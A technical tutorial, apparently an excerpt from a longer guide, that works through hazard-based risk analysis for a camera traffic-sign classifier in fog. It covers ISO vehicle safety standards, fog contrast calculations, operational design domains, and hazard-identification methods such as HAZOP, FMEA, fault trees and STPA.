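# Hazard-based risk analysis for narrow AI systems, worked through for a traffic-sign classifier in fog

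## Hazard, harm and likelihood in a system with one purpose

Hazard-based risk analysis is a way of working out in advance what dangerous behaviour a system could show, what chain of events would lead from that behaviour to someone being hurt, and how likely that chain of events is. The method works best on systems with a single job, such as a traffic-sign classifier. This is software, trained on labelled photographs, that takes images from a car's front camera and outputs which sign, if any, they show.

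Suppose a car has a speed and stop control that acts on this output, and a driver who supervises the control and is meant to step in when it goes wrong. The car is approaching a stop sign at a rural junction at 80 km/h, in fog with a visibility of 100 m, the distance at which the fog reduces a dark object's contrast with the sky to 5%. At that speed, the car covers the last 100 m before the sign in four and a half seconds. The sign is faint in the camera image and the classifier does not report it, so the control does not brake. The driver, looking into the same fog, does not brake either. The car enters the junction without stopping and collides with another car that is crossing. The crash breaks the other driver's ribs.

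### The terms

Most of the vocabulary for such a chain comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the main safety standards for road vehicles. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares and criticises ISO's definitions. ISO defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, which here means the broken ribs but not the wrecked cars. An analyst working to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, would list the cars too, because that standard also covers damage to property, animals and the environment.

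A hazard is a behaviour of the whole vehicle that could cause harm, which in the example is entering the junction without stopping. A hazardous event is a hazard occurring in a situation where it can injure someone, such as failing to stop while another car is crossing. If the junction were empty, failing to stop would still be a hazard but not a hazardous event. The harm pathway is the whole chain of events from the fog to the injury, which the analyst writes down before anything has happened. One hazard usually has several pathways. For example, a cyclist could be crossing instead of a car, or low sun could hide the sign instead of fog.

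Two more terms describe the early links of the chain. A functional insufficiency is a limit of the design or specification that can produce a hazard even though nothing is broken. In this case, it is the classifier's weakness on low-contrast images. A triggering condition is a circumstance that turns such a limit into hazardous behaviour, in this case fog. A car with this weakness can drive for years in clear weather without any consequence.

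Severity is the extent of the harm, from a bruise to a death. Likelihood is how often the harm occurs, and it is meaningful only with a denominator, such as per encounter with a sign, per hour of driving, or per year for every car of that model. Each event in the chain only sometimes leads to the next, so the injury is much less likely than the missed sign. Risk is the combination of likelihood and severity. An analyst can multiply the two if good numbers are available, or look up coarse ratings in a table if they are not.

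ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but Koopman and Widen point out that in practice carmakers assess each hazard separately and call the vehicle safe if no single hazard carries an unreasonable risk, with no explicit duty to add the risks up. This matters even for a system as small as the sign classifier. If an engineer sets the classifier to report a stop sign on weaker evidence in murky images, it will miss fewer real signs and report more that are not there. An analyst who looked only at missed signs would see only an improvement, because the car stops more reliably at junctions. But the car also brakes more often for nothing on the open road, where the driver behind may run into it.

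### A misread sign is a cause, and the hazard comes later

There are good reasons to distinguish the classifier's error from the hazard, even though the error is what went wrong and what a laboratory can count.

Many errors lead to no hazard. A camera taking 30 images a second photographs the sign about 135 times in those last 100 m, and one wrong classification among 135 may change nothing if the control system combines the results. A stored map may also record the stop sign, or the driver may know the junction and brake.

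The hazard can also occur without any classifier error. The brakes may fail, or a hedge may hide the sign completely. Koopman and Widen cite a real case in which a driving automation system was programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). The US road safety regulator treated this as a safety defect, and a recall followed. An analysis of classifier accuracy alone would have missed this defect, because the cars were doing what their designers intended and would have done the same with a perfect sign classifier.

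A wrong label has no fixed severity, because severity depends on speed, who is crossing and what the whole car does. Missing a stop sign may cause no harm at the exit of an empty car park but a death at a rural crossroads.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on modelling errors in AI-based driving functions, describes the sequence in ISO's terms. A triggering condition activates an insufficiency in one element of the system, that element produces a hazardously wrong output, and the output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Other elements and the driver also influence that behaviour.

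ISO moved towards this position between the 2021 draft and the published version of *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. In the draft, a hazard arose from the hazardous behaviour "of the system", which a reader could take to mean the classifier. The published wording, as quoted by Koopman and Widen, puts the behaviour "at the vehicle level". *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither of ISO's two main vehicle safety standards defines "hazardous behaviour", and that defining it from related terms is circular because those terms already depend on it. Strictly, ISO's hazard is a source of harm that the behaviour causes. Treating the behaviour itself as the hazard avoids the circularity and makes no practical difference for a car that fails to stop.

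### What a fixed purpose gives the analyst

The classifier's function is known. Every image of a road sign has a right answer, and two people with a list of signs will nearly always agree on it. Whether the classifier has made an error is therefore a matter of fact, which is less common in AI than readers might expect.

The wrong outputs form a finite list. A classifier that knows 40 kinds of sign can get a stop sign wrong in 40 ways, by reporting one of the 39 others or nothing. That makes 1,600 possible errors across all 40 signs, plus 40 kinds of phantom sign, and most of them lead to one of a few vehicle behaviours, such as failing to stop or braking without cause. The list doesn't cover timing. If the classifier reports the stop sign 20 m before the line, its answer is correct but too late, because a car at 80 km/h cannot stop in 20 m.

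The user is also known, at least by role. They are a licensed driver in the driving seat with a duty to watch the road, but they may not perform that duty. Koopman and Widen describe repeated crashes, several of them fatal, in which cars under one driving automation system hit stopped or crossing vehicles. The manufacturer held that drivers should avoid such situations themselves. The analyst therefore has to estimate how attentive the driver will be.

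Engineers can describe the environment in an operational design domain, which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. They can state, for example, whether it includes fog with a visibility of 100 m. They can also count encounters. The natural unit is the approach, one encounter between the car and one sign, made up of many camera frames. Approaches give the analyst a denominator, so tests can measure the rate of missed stop signs per foggy approach, and data from a fleet can later confirm or contradict that rate.

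General-purpose AI offers little of this. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, use the term for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. A developer who releases a language model does not know whether the next user wants a poem, a tax return or a computer program, and so cannot list the possible wrong answers in advance. Bengio and colleagues add that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, and that pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". Tests of a sign classifier can also mislead if the test photographs look unlike the road, but the plain remedy is to photograph more roads.

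The same difference affects how precisely anyone can state a likelihood. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, a technique the Apollo programme made prominent, to estimate how probable a damaging sequence of events is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the technique does not carry over directly to general-purpose AI. An engineer can represent a power grid as generators, lines and transformers, find the failure rate of each, and combine the rates. A modern neural network does not divide into components in this way. General-purpose systems can also fail through sequences of events that no analyst mapped. The paper therefore recommends estimating likelihood and severity in coarse bands, for example by order of magnitude, and recording the assumptions behind each estimate.

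Part of that objection applies to the sign classifier too, since it is normally also a neural network and nobody can give failure rates for its individual layers. But the analysis doesn't need them. Because the task and the list of outputs are fixed, the analyst can treat the whole network as a single part and measure its error rate from outside, much as an engineer measures a relay's. This works only while the network stays the same. A software update can in effect install a different part, and the old error rate may not apply to it.

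### What it does not give

A fixed purpose limits the classifier's outputs but does little to limit its inputs, because the road is an open environment. Signs fade, lean and collect snow, and road crews put up temporary ones. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. If the list of 40 signs omits one that exists, the classifier has no correct label for it.

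ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality for Automated Driving Systems* that the aim is to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Fog at a stop sign becomes a known scenario once the analyst writes it down. Unknown scenarios are hard to illustrate except in hindsight. Koopman and Widen give the example of a robotaxi that tracked the front half of a long articulated bus, disregarded the back half, and drove into it. Detecting vehicles is also a narrow, well-defined task, but no one had listed the way such a bus bends as a hazard in time. Koopman and Widen note that ISO's approach presumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before the cars go on sale. This is still a presumption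 for one classifier and a few dozen signs, though a more plausible one than for a driverless taxi.

Writing down an operational design domain also does not keep the car inside it. A pilot is supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Unless a supervised car detects the fog and switches the control off, the equivalent judgement falls to the driver, who has no gauge showing whether visibility is 150 m or 100 m. Koopman and Widen report at least 14 crashes with emergency response vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death, that led to a recall. Investigators did not trace the crashes to one reproducible defect. The common theme was that the system did not enforce its own operating limits and did too little to keep drivers attentive. The car in the fog could have both weaknesses.

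### Three standards

Three ISO documents divide up the causes of a hazard, and carmakers use them together.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems, including their software, malfunction. It contains the industry's standard procedure for hazard analysis and standard scale for how strict safety measures must be. The current edition, the second, dates from December 2018. A revision is under way, and the comment period on a working draft of Part 1 closed on 3 March 2026.

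ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), deals with harm that can occur without a fault. The standard covers systems that sense their surroundings, at every level of driving automation from 1 (the car controls either speed or steering under supervision) to 5 (no driver needed). It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as driver inattention. The first edition, published in June 2022, is still current. ISO began work on a draft revision on 3 July 2026, so far with the same scope.

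ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts the other two to components that use AI, and focuses mainly on machine learning. It covers topics including training data, testing and the safety requirements an AI component must meet, but explicitly leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards. "PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full International Standard. ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, and on 7 October registered a project for a full standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, whose first part will cover definitions and concepts.

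The fog example falls mainly under ISO 21448, because the car does not stop even though the camera works and the software runs as written. ISO 26262 assumes that a system is safe if it does what its designers intended, and fog is one case where that assumption fails. Which standard applies depends on what made the image faint. If the heater behind the windscreen had burnt out and the glass had misted over, the same missed sign and the same collision would have begun with a fault, and ISO 26262 would apply.

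### The order of the steps

The analyst starts by describing the classifier, the control that uses it and the fog it will operate in, because nobody can list the ways a function can go wrong without knowing what it is for. The analyst then lists the hazards and writes down the ways each could lead to injury. Each hazard is rated for severity, for exposure (how often the car is in the situation) and for controllability (how likely the driver or other road users are to prevent the injury once the hazard has occurred).

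Once the analyst has identified the hazards, it makes sense to measure how often the classifier misreads signs in fog, and to work out how many approaches a test needs for a low error rate to be meaningful. The analyst uses these measurements to calculate how likely an injury is, and can then judge whether the risk is acceptable, change the system if it is not, and assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all the measures to reduce it. Crash records and data from cars on the road provide a check on the result.

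ISO's SOTIF standard follows much the same sequence, from specification through hazards and triggering conditions to testing and monitoring in use. In practice, analysts have to repeat earlier steps. If the engineers decide that the car should slow to 50 km/h in fog, they change how severe a collision would be, how much time there is to read the sign and how the car behaves in front of following drivers, so the analyst has to start again from the description.

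## Describing the sign classifier, its use and the fog it meets

The analysis starts from a written description of what the classifier is for, which parts of the car act on its output, and the conditions in which they must work. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, give a compact example for an emergency brake on a test robot. They list the sensors (four lidars, one at each corner, which measure distance with laser light), give the formula for the distance at which the robot must brake, and set the scenario on a simple one-way road in clear weather with a stationary object at the end. They can then change one condition at a time, to snow, fog or a wet surface, and work out what would go wrong.

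The analyst also has to draw a boundary around the system. For the car in the fog, a sensible boundary includes the camera, the patch of windscreen in front of it, the software, the stored map and the command to the brakes. The windscreen is easy to forget because software engineers don't work on it. The brakes themselves, the sign, the crossing traffic and the driver are outside the boundary, although the description still has to state what the driver sees and has to do.

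### From the camera to the brakes

Many systems split the classifier's job into detection and classification. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) describes a typical arrangement. The software adjusts the colours of the camera image or separates the image by colour, picks out regions that may contain a sign, and passes them to a neural network that names the sign. If detection misses a region that contains a sign, the network never receives it and cannot name the sign.

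A tracker then links the results from successive frames so that one odd frame doesn't make the car brake, but this delays the car's response. If the tracker waits for ten matching frames from a camera taking 30 a second, a car going 80 km/h travels another 7 m before responding.

Next, the software may compare the result with a map. The description must state what happens when the two disagree. In the running example, the control acts only on signs the camera reads, so a stop sign that appears only on the map does not stop the car. A different design could brake for the map entry alone, but it would also brake at junctions where the council has removed the sign and the map is out of date. Finally, the control selects an action and sends a command.

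Expósito Jiménez and colleagues divide such a chain into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation, to find which stage each condition affects. Fog mostly affects sensing, while a wet road affects actuation because the tyres grip less. The likely error also depends on the type of sensor. The lidars on their robot can register fog droplets as an object, so the likely error is unnecessary braking. A camera in the same fog is more likely to miss something that is there.

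### Four uses of the same output

The same classifier can sit behind very different functions, and Carlton and Eshete give examples of each from cars on the road in 2023.

The least hazardous use is a dashboard display, such as the one in some Volvos that shows the current speed limit. If the classifier misses a sign, the display shows an old limit or nothing, and the driver keeps watching the road.

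Volvo also offers a warning, either a flashing light or a sound, when the car exceeds the limit it has read. If the camera misses a sign, the driver gets no warning and cannot tell whether the car is within the limit or the sign was missed. It helps if the classifier can output "unsure" as well as "no sign", and the description should state whether it can.

In driver-supervised control, the car acts while the driver watches. Ford's adaptive cruise control slows the car when it reads a limit below the set speed. The closest match to the running example is a feature Tesla was testing at the time, which used forward cameras and GPS data to slow for traffic lights and stop signs. The car announced on its screen that it was about to slow, then stopped at the line unless the driver confirmed that it should continue. This confirmation guards against unnecessary stops, but it does not help when the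 car misses a sign, because the car then makes no announcement.

A driverless car has nobody in the driving seat to watch the road. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras, lidar and radar with detailed maps that the company makes before it operates in an area, so a faint sign need not be the car's only evidence of a junction.

The same classifier error needs a separate risk rating for each use. If a supplier's test report covers only dashboard displays, an analyst cannot apply its conclusions to a car that brakes by itself.

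### What fog does to the image

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light travelling from the sign to the camera goes astray, and the sign's contrast falls with distance. Contrast here means the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) gives the standard formula, which Koschmieder established in 1924, in its guide to instruments, WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*:

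C(d) = C₀ · exp(−βd)

C₀ is the contrast close up, d is the distance in metres, and β measures how much light the fog removes per metre. Setting the remaining contrast to 5% at the visibility V gives β = ln(20)/V, or about 3/V. When visibility is 100 m, β is about 0.03 per metre.

The droplets also scatter daylight into the camera from the side, which lays a pale haze over everything. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, set out the usual model, which combines the two effects:

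I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness that reaches the camera, J is the brightness the object would have in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze at a great distance, and t is the share of the object's light that gets through.

Suppose that in clear air the white letters on a stop sign have a brightness of 200 and the red face has 60, and that the haze has a brightness of 180. At a distance where 12% of the light gets through, the letters come out at about 182 and the red at about 166. The difference between them has shrunk from 140 to about 16. Software can stretch it back to 140, but doing so also amplifies the camera's noise.

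Most of this haze forms close to the car. When visibility is 100 m, half the haze on a line of sight to the horizon comes from the first 23 m.

Koschmieder's law applies to an object seen against the horizon sky, with even lighting along the whole path, whereas a stop sign often stands in front of a hedge. The brightness difference between the sign's letters and its face still shrinks by the factor t, because both are at the same distance. Ding and colleagues warn that cameras store brightness in ordinary image files on a nonlinear scale, and that ignoring this when applying the model biases the estimate of β.

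### Where the car has to read the sign

At 80 km/h the car travels 22.2 m each second. Allow 1 s between recognising the sign and braking, and then braking at 5 m/s², the values Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use for their robot. The stopping distance is

22.2 × 1 + 22.2² / (2 × 5) ≈ 22 + 49 ≈ 72 m.

So the system must recognise the sign by the time it is 72 m away. With V = 100 m, the sign at that distance keeps exp(−3 × 0.72), or about 12%, of its contrast. If the camera first detects the sign at 100 m, where 5% is left, the classifier and tracker have 1.3 s to recognise it.

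The result is sensitive to the reaction time. With 2 s instead of 1 s, the car needs 94 m to stop, and the contrast at that distance is only 6%. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also allow for the vehicle speeding up at 2 m/s² during the reaction time, in case it was accelerating when the obstacle appeared. The same allowance here would raise the stopping distance from 72 m to 82 m and cut the contrast to 9%. A description that gives a stopping distance should therefore also give the assumptions behind it.

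Whether 12% is enough has to be measured, because a camera may well read a sign the driver cannot see, or fail on one the driver can. The 5% in the definition of visibility is a convention based on human eyes, which themselves vary a lot. WMO cites 1952 tests in which ten young airmen, trained as weather observers, needed 3.3% contrast on average, with individual results from below 1% to above 20%. *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media* (2024) argues that models built on human thresholds need revising, because modern sensors and signal processing can recover much more from a faint image.

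How well the classifier can read a sign depends on the sign's size in the image as well as its contrast. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes in fog, uses cameras that spread 1,280 pixels over a 100° field of view. At 72 m, a stop sign 75 cm across would be about 6 pixels wide, which leaves very little detail to read even on a clear day. If the same pixels covered 30°, the sign would be about 25 pixels wide. The camera's resolution and field of view therefore belong in the description alongside the fog.

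### Why "light fog" cannot be tested

The operational design domain has to state which fog the system should handle. ISO 34503 is a standard for writing such statements. Under its draft, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the definition "needs to be testable" and its boundary must be objective. Words like "light" and "heavy" don't meet this requirement because people who work on automated driving use them for very different conditions.

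*Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017), which introduced the widely used Foggy Cityscapes set of artificially fogged street images, uses the meteorological definition of fog, visibility below 1 km. Its three fog levels range in visibility from 600 m down to 150 m. Panwar and colleagues start "light" fog at about 165 m, which Expósito Jiménez and colleagues would class as "heavy", their term for anything below 200 m. Waymo's *A fog blog* (2021) describes 500 m as "very foggy". The table applies the contrast law to each of these visibilities at the 72 m stopping distance.

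| Visibility | Contrast left at 72 m | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 70% | Foggy Cityscapes, thinnest level |
| 500 m | 65% | Waymo, "very foggy" |
| 200 m | 34% | Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, upper limit of "heavy" |
| 165 m | 27% | Panwar and colleagues, "light" |
| 150 m | 24% | Foggy Cityscapes, thickest level |
| 100 m | 12% | Panwar and colleagues, "moderate" |
| 50 m | 1% | Panwar and colleagues, "dense" |

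A supplier could test a classifier in fog of 600 m and truthfully report that it works in light fog. The carmaker might then put it in a car that meets fog of 165 m, where the sign has well under half as much contrast. The problem also exists in products. Shakeri (2024), in slides for the German Aerospace Center, lists "heavy fog" among the conditions in which Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot asks the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz may have a figure for "heavy fog", but an outsider cannot test against the phrase alone.

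### Writing fog as a measurable condition

BSI, the British standards body, provides most of the units needed in BSI's *PAS 1883:2020*, a list of conditions that an operational design domain should cover. (BSI withdrew that edition in March 2025 and replaced it with BSI's *PAS 1883:2025*, a guide to applying ISO 34503.) It puts fog in metres of meteorological optical range, and light in lux. Day means more than 2,000 lx and night less than 1 lx. An entry for the sign classifier might read:

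The control is off unless visibility is at least 100 m by day or 200 m at night. Day means light levels above 2,000 lx, and night means levels below 1 lx with dipped headlights on. The wipers must also have cleared the windscreen in front of the camera within the last 10 seconds.

The numbers are illustrative, but a test engineer could set up and check each condition. The engineer would also notice at once that the conditions leave out dusk, between 1 and 2,000 lx.

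Test results need narrower visibility bands than the entry uses. When visibility is "100 m or more", the sign keeps between 12% and nearly all of its contrast at 72 m, so an average over that range would mostly reflect the easier conditions. Weather services report low visibility in steps of 100 m, which is still too coarse because contrast at 72 m nearly triples as visibility rises from 100 m to 200 m. One solution is to set the band edges by the remaining contrast, which makes the bands narrow in thick fog and wide in thin fog.

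Night needs its own entry because the daytime formulas stop working. The car's headlights illuminate nearby droplets far more strongly than distant ones, and the camera looks out through this bright patch, an effect called backscatter. Their light also has to cross the fog twice, to the sign and back. At 72 m with V = 100 m, 12% of the light survives each crossing, so a little over 1% returns. The sign's reflective surface makes up for some of this loss by sending light back towards its source. Visibility in metres is a poor guide to what the camera can see at night. By WMO's figures, an ordinary 100 W bulb can be visible at 345 m on a completely dark night when visibility is 100 m. The entry should state which lamps are on, and tests have to use the same ones. Half of Panwar and colleagues' scenes are at night, yet their formula for camera fog is the daytime one, with no separate term for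 headlights.

The state of the lens or windscreen is a separate condition. Waymo reports that fog can leave tiny droplets on its sensors, which it cleans with water-repellent films, puffs of air and wipers. Waymo (2026) adds that cameras on conventional cars can struggle with raindrops, grime and ice. Water on the glass also spoils test data. Ding and colleagues looked for earlier recordings of real fog and found that in one dataset's only stereo sequence from a moving car, water on the camera casing blocked much of the view. A classifier may fail on such images because of the water, which a better wiper would remedy.

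### When the car cannot measure the fog

BSI notes that drivers should not be able to switch on a driver-supervised feature when conditions are outside its design domain. But neither BSI's list nor ISO's draft sets out how to monitor those conditions, and an ordinary car has no visibility meter.

The instruments that meteorologists use to measure visibility are hard to use on a car. A transmissometer sends a beam of light to a receiver and measures how much arrives. It works for visibilities of roughly 1 to 25 times the length of the beam, so measuring 100 m takes a beam of at least 4 m, about the length of a small car. More compact instruments measure scattered light in a small volume of air, but they sample the fog at one spot, and the fog that matters lies between the car and the sign. Weather stations are even further away. Waymo's *What's in the forecast* (2022) points out that they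 are typically at airports, and that conditions can differ a lot between San Francisco's airport and a district of the same city.

A car can try to estimate visibility from its own images. Ding and colleagues do this with a stereo camera, by following the same objects over many frames and fitting the haze formula to how their brightness changes with distance. On three sets of synthetic images, with visibilities from 30 to 80 m, the typical error in β was between 9% and 21%. With an error of 21%, a reading of 100 m could come from fog with a visibility anywhere between about 79 and 121 m, on either side of the limit in the entry above. The method is for daytime only. Some of its poorest estimates of the haze's brightness came from countryside scenes with few features to follow, so it may have the same problem at a rural junction. Ding and colleagues also drove through real fog, where the estimates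 rose and fell with the fog's apparent thickness, but they had no true values to compare them with.

Waymo has gone further with more equipment. It combines camera, lidar and radar data into a measure of visibility, which it developed using readings from dedicated visibility sensors. Its fleet also maps fog as it moves across a city. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) states that its cars now drive in fog. A privately owned car with one front camera has much less data for judging visibility.

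If the map records where the signs are, the car could instead note how far away it was when it first read each one. This measures the classifier's range directly, which is more useful than measuring visibility. But on a country road the stop sign may be the first sign for several kilometres, so the car would have no recent measurement to use.

That leaves the driver to judge the visibility. WMO reports that, compared with instruments, observers overestimated visibility by about 15% in daylight and 30% in the dark. Most drivers have no training in judging it. If the car cannot detect the limit and the driver is likely to misjudge it, the analyst should assume that the control will sometimes be on in fog thicker than the design domain allows, and include those approaches in the analysis.

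## Finding the hazards and writing down how each leads to injury

Once the description is written, the analyst has to list what the car might do if the classifier is wrong in fog, and write down how each action could injure someone.

### Guide words

Many teams start with guide words, short prompts such as "no", "more" and "late" that they apply to each function of the system in turn. The chemical industry developed this technique, hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), in the early 1970s. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve that lets through too much flow, where "too much" is the guide word. It also points out that the standard list has no guide words for an automated vehicle's tasks, so analysts have to adapt it. But according to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there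 is no systematic way to adapt the list to a new field, and the results become doubtful with too many or too few guide words.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes how a team pairs each guide word with an attribute of the function. Five guide words cover the attributes that matter for the sign classifier: whether it reports a sign, which sign it reports, when, and how steadily.

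| Guide word | Stop sign | Speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The car enters the junction without stopping | The car keeps to the old limit, which is dangerous if the new one is lower |
| Wrong | The car obeys some other sign and does not stop | Too high (30 read as 80): the car drives through a village at 80 km/h. Too low (80 read as 30): the car brakes on the open road |
| Late | The car stops beyond the line, or crosses it at speed | The car enters the village too fast and then brakes |
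| Spurious | The car stops where there is no junction | The car slows down or speeds up for a limit that does not exist |
| Flickering | The car brakes, lets go and brakes again, and may overrun the line | The car alternates between two speeds, which following drivers cannot predict |

The entries cover four hazards: failing to stop, stopping in the wrong place, driving too fast and slowing without cause. It is easy to overlook the case where the classifier reads a speed limit as lower than it is, because slow driving seems safe.

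"Late" covers different outcomes. At 80 km/h, the car needs 72 m to stop, including the distance it covers in the 1 s between recognising the sign and braking. If it recognises the sign 65 m from the line, it stops about 7 m past the line, in the path of crossing traffic. If it recognises the sign at 50 m, it crosses the line at 53 km/h. If it recognises the sign at 20 m, it crosses at the full 80 km/h because the brakes have not yet come on. The analyst should list these outcomes separately, because a car standing in the junction and a car speeding through it injure people in different ways.

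A team can also apply guide words to the braking. *STEAM & MoSAFE*, by Krzysztof Czarnecki and Hiroshi Kuwajima, does this for an automated speed control, where too little braking leads to a collision with the vehicle ahead and too much leads to a collision from behind. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues also found two opposite hazards in an emergency brake, which can act too late or too weakly to avoid hitting an obstacle, or brake hard for an object that is not there.

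### Three ways to trace the causes

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from the parts. The analyst lists every part inside the system boundary, writes down how each could fail, and traces the effect on the car's behaviour. For example, a worn wiper blade might leave a smear in front of the camera, so the classifier misses a stop sign and the car does not stop. The analyst also scores each failure for how severe its worst effect would be, how often it occurs and how likely someone is to detect it.

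Going through the parts one by one is a good way to catch minor ones, such as the windscreen heater. The method is weaker on hazards that need several things to go wrong together, and on hazards where nothing fails. Fog gets a row only if the analyst counts "cannot read a low-contrast sign" as a way for a working classifier to fail. The cars programmed to roll through stop signs would get no row, because every part worked as designed.

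A fault tree runs the other way, from an injury or a hazard back to its causes. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, trace the technique to Bell Laboratories, which developed it in the early 1960s to analyse the US Air Force's Minuteman missile. The analyst asks what would have to be true for the event to happen, joins the answers with "and" or "or", and repeats the question for each answer. For the collision at the junction, the top of the tree might look like this:

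- The cars collide if **all** of these are true:
  - The car enters the junction without stopping, because **both** of these are true:
    - The control does not brake in time, because **any** of these is true: fog hides the sign from the camera, a hedge hides it, or the brake command gets lost.
    - The driver does not brake in time.
  - Another car is crossing.
  - The other driver does not avoid the collision.

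The analyst then looks for the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the collision. One combination is fog, a driver who does not brake, a crossing car, and another driver who does not get out of the way. The tree also helps the analyst notice that fog belongs in several branches, because it hides the sign from both the camera and the driver and hides the cars from each other. An analyst who treated those branches as independent would greatly underestimate how likely the combination is.

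A fault tree covers only the event at its top. The tree for this collision, however detailed, will not include a car that stops on the open road for a sign that does not exist. Analysts have to identify that hazard separately and draw another tree for the injury it leads to.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls the car and what information each controller receives, then asks how each command could be unsafe. For the command to brake at a stop sign, there are four main possibilities:

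- The control does not brake although there is a stop sign ahead.
- The control brakes although there is no sign.
- The control brakes too late.
- The control releases the brakes before the car has stopped.

The driver is a controller too, and can fail to brake, leave the control on in fog that is too thick for it, or override a correct stop with the accelerator. The analyst asks why each of these might happen. A driver might not brake because the dashboard shows the same "active" symbol in fog as in sunshine, and because the car has stopped at this junction every day for a month. No part has failed and the driver's belief that the car will stop is understandable, so an analyst who looks only for failures could easily miss this pathway. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) lists all three methods and singles out STPA as important for finding non-obvious,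 dangerous interactions between components.

The method produces a lot of paperwork. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) applied it to one hazard of a driverless car, getting too close to a pedestrian. The team split the hazard into two vehicle behaviours, failing to stop and leaving the lane. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions, set aside two that involved remote human operators, and wrote 103 scenarios for the other 12. Of these scenarios, 55 could arise without a fault, and the team linked them to 18 triggering conditions, such as low sun. Some conditions appeared in more than 40 scenarios.

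STPA also requires the analyst to write down the hazards before starting. Graubohm and colleagues criticise several papers that present the method as a way to find hazards. They warn that if the analyst forgets a vehicle behaviour, the analysis will miss the control actions and scenarios that would have followed from it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared the three methods in an experiment with 21 students, most of them new to safety analysis. Three groups of seven each analysed a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method each time. On average, STPA accounted for 44% of the safety requirements that the groups reported, FMEA for 33% and fault trees for 23%. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes compared with 94 and 88 for the other two. The evidence is weak because each method produced only three group reports, and a member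 of the researchers' group was developing software for STPA. Nobody had a complete list of requirements to check the reports against, so the percentages are shares of what the students found, and the experiment cannot show how much all three methods missed.

Analysts often combine methods. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies guide words and STPA to a system that steers a car along a motorway and changes lanes. It lists four vehicle-level hazards, 59 events in which the system's own limits could trigger a hazard, and 22 events involving foreseeable misuse. For the sign classifier, a sensible plan is to use guide words to find the hazards, a fault tree for each hazard, FMEA to check that the trees have not missed a part, and STPA for the driver's role.

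### From fog to hazard in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, provides a common form for recording the results of these methods. It describes how a triggering condition, such as fog, acts on a functional insufficiency, such as the classifier's weakness with low contrast, and causes the car to behave hazardously.

The insufficiency can be in the classifier's performance or in its specification. A classifier that misses one faint sign in five performs badly, and more foggy training photographs might help. If the engineers only required it to read signs from 50 m, which is too close for a car at 80 km/h to stop, the classifier could pass every test and the car would still run through the junction. The engineers would then need to change the requirement.

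Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort conditions by whether they change what the sensors receive and whether they change the chance that hazardous behaviour leads to harm. Faded paint on the sign changes only the camera image, while road grip changes only the chance of harm. Fog changes both, because it obscures the sign from the camera and hides the car from the crossing driver. An analyst who treats fog only as a cause of the missed sign will overestimate how often the crossing driver avoids the collision.

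Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that analysts always need to identify triggering conditions. A neural network may miss a particular sign because of its background or some pattern of noise that nobody can describe in words. To prove the cause, an engineer would need images that differ only in that respect. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest dividing the driving conditions into categories, guided by known triggering conditions, and measuring the error rate in each. An analyst may be able to judge the risk from these rates without knowing the cause, though knowing it would still help engineers fix the weakness.

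### When wrong frames add up to a hazard

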